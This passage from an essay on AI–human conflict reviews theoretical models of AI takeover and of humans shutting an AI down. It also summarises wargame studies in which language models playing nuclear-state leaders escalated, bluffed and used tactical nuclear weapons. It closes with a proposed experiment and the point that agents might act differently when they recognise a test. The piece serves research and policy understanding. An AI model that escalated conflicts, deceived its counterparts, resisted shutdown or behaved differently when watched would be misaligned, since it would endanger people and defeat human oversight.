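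Mohseni, Saklakov and Goldstein disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Goldstein studies a period in which either side might win, and sets aside AIs so powerful that they would lose almost nothing by fighting people. Saklakov assumes that the AI would certainly win, but that people have a chance to shut it down first. For most of his results, Mohseni sets the damage people can do to zero. Human deterrence is most useful in the period Goldstein studies, but that is also when people would have the strongest reason to attack, before the AI became stronger. Mohseni wants people to use that time to preserve their ability to inflict losses and to secure binding commitments from AIs.

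### Language models in simulated crises

These models assume that AIs weigh costs and benefits. Researchers have also tested how existing language models behave when playing the leaders of rival states.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, eight agents running the same model governed eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful negotiation to a full nuclear attack. The researchers began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each version ten times. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. On rare occasions they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

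In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a similar experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. On every turn, the models assessed the crisis and predicted their rival's next move. They then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ, so they were able to bluff.

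At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to make concessions or surrender. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. Proof that both sides meant what they said tended to speed up the conflict instead of preventing it. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive when time was running out.

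Payne's results are good evidence that current models can reason about bluffing, reputation and an opponent's beliefs. They are also a warning to governments that might ask such models for advice in a crisis. Mutually assured destruction depends on fear, which a model lacks if it treats a nuclear strike as one more move in a game.

The games are much weaker evidence of how AIs would behave when acting for themselves. The models were playing human leaders and lost nothing themselves when their imaginary countries were destroyed. They may have drawn on thrillers and war-gaming manuals as well as on strategic reasoning. Twenty-one games with three models and one set of rules also cannot show how often real crises would escalate, especially when a deadline can change a model's behaviour so much.

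A more informative experiment would put at risk something the agents needed for a task they were already pursuing. Researchers could give several agents separate shares of computing power in a closed system, let them threaten or trade with one another, and vary how much of one another's code they could see. They could then measure whether the agents kept their promises, whether visible code led to secret deals, and whether the agents spared a weaker participant that had nothing to offer. A capable agent that recognised the test might still behave differently outside it.
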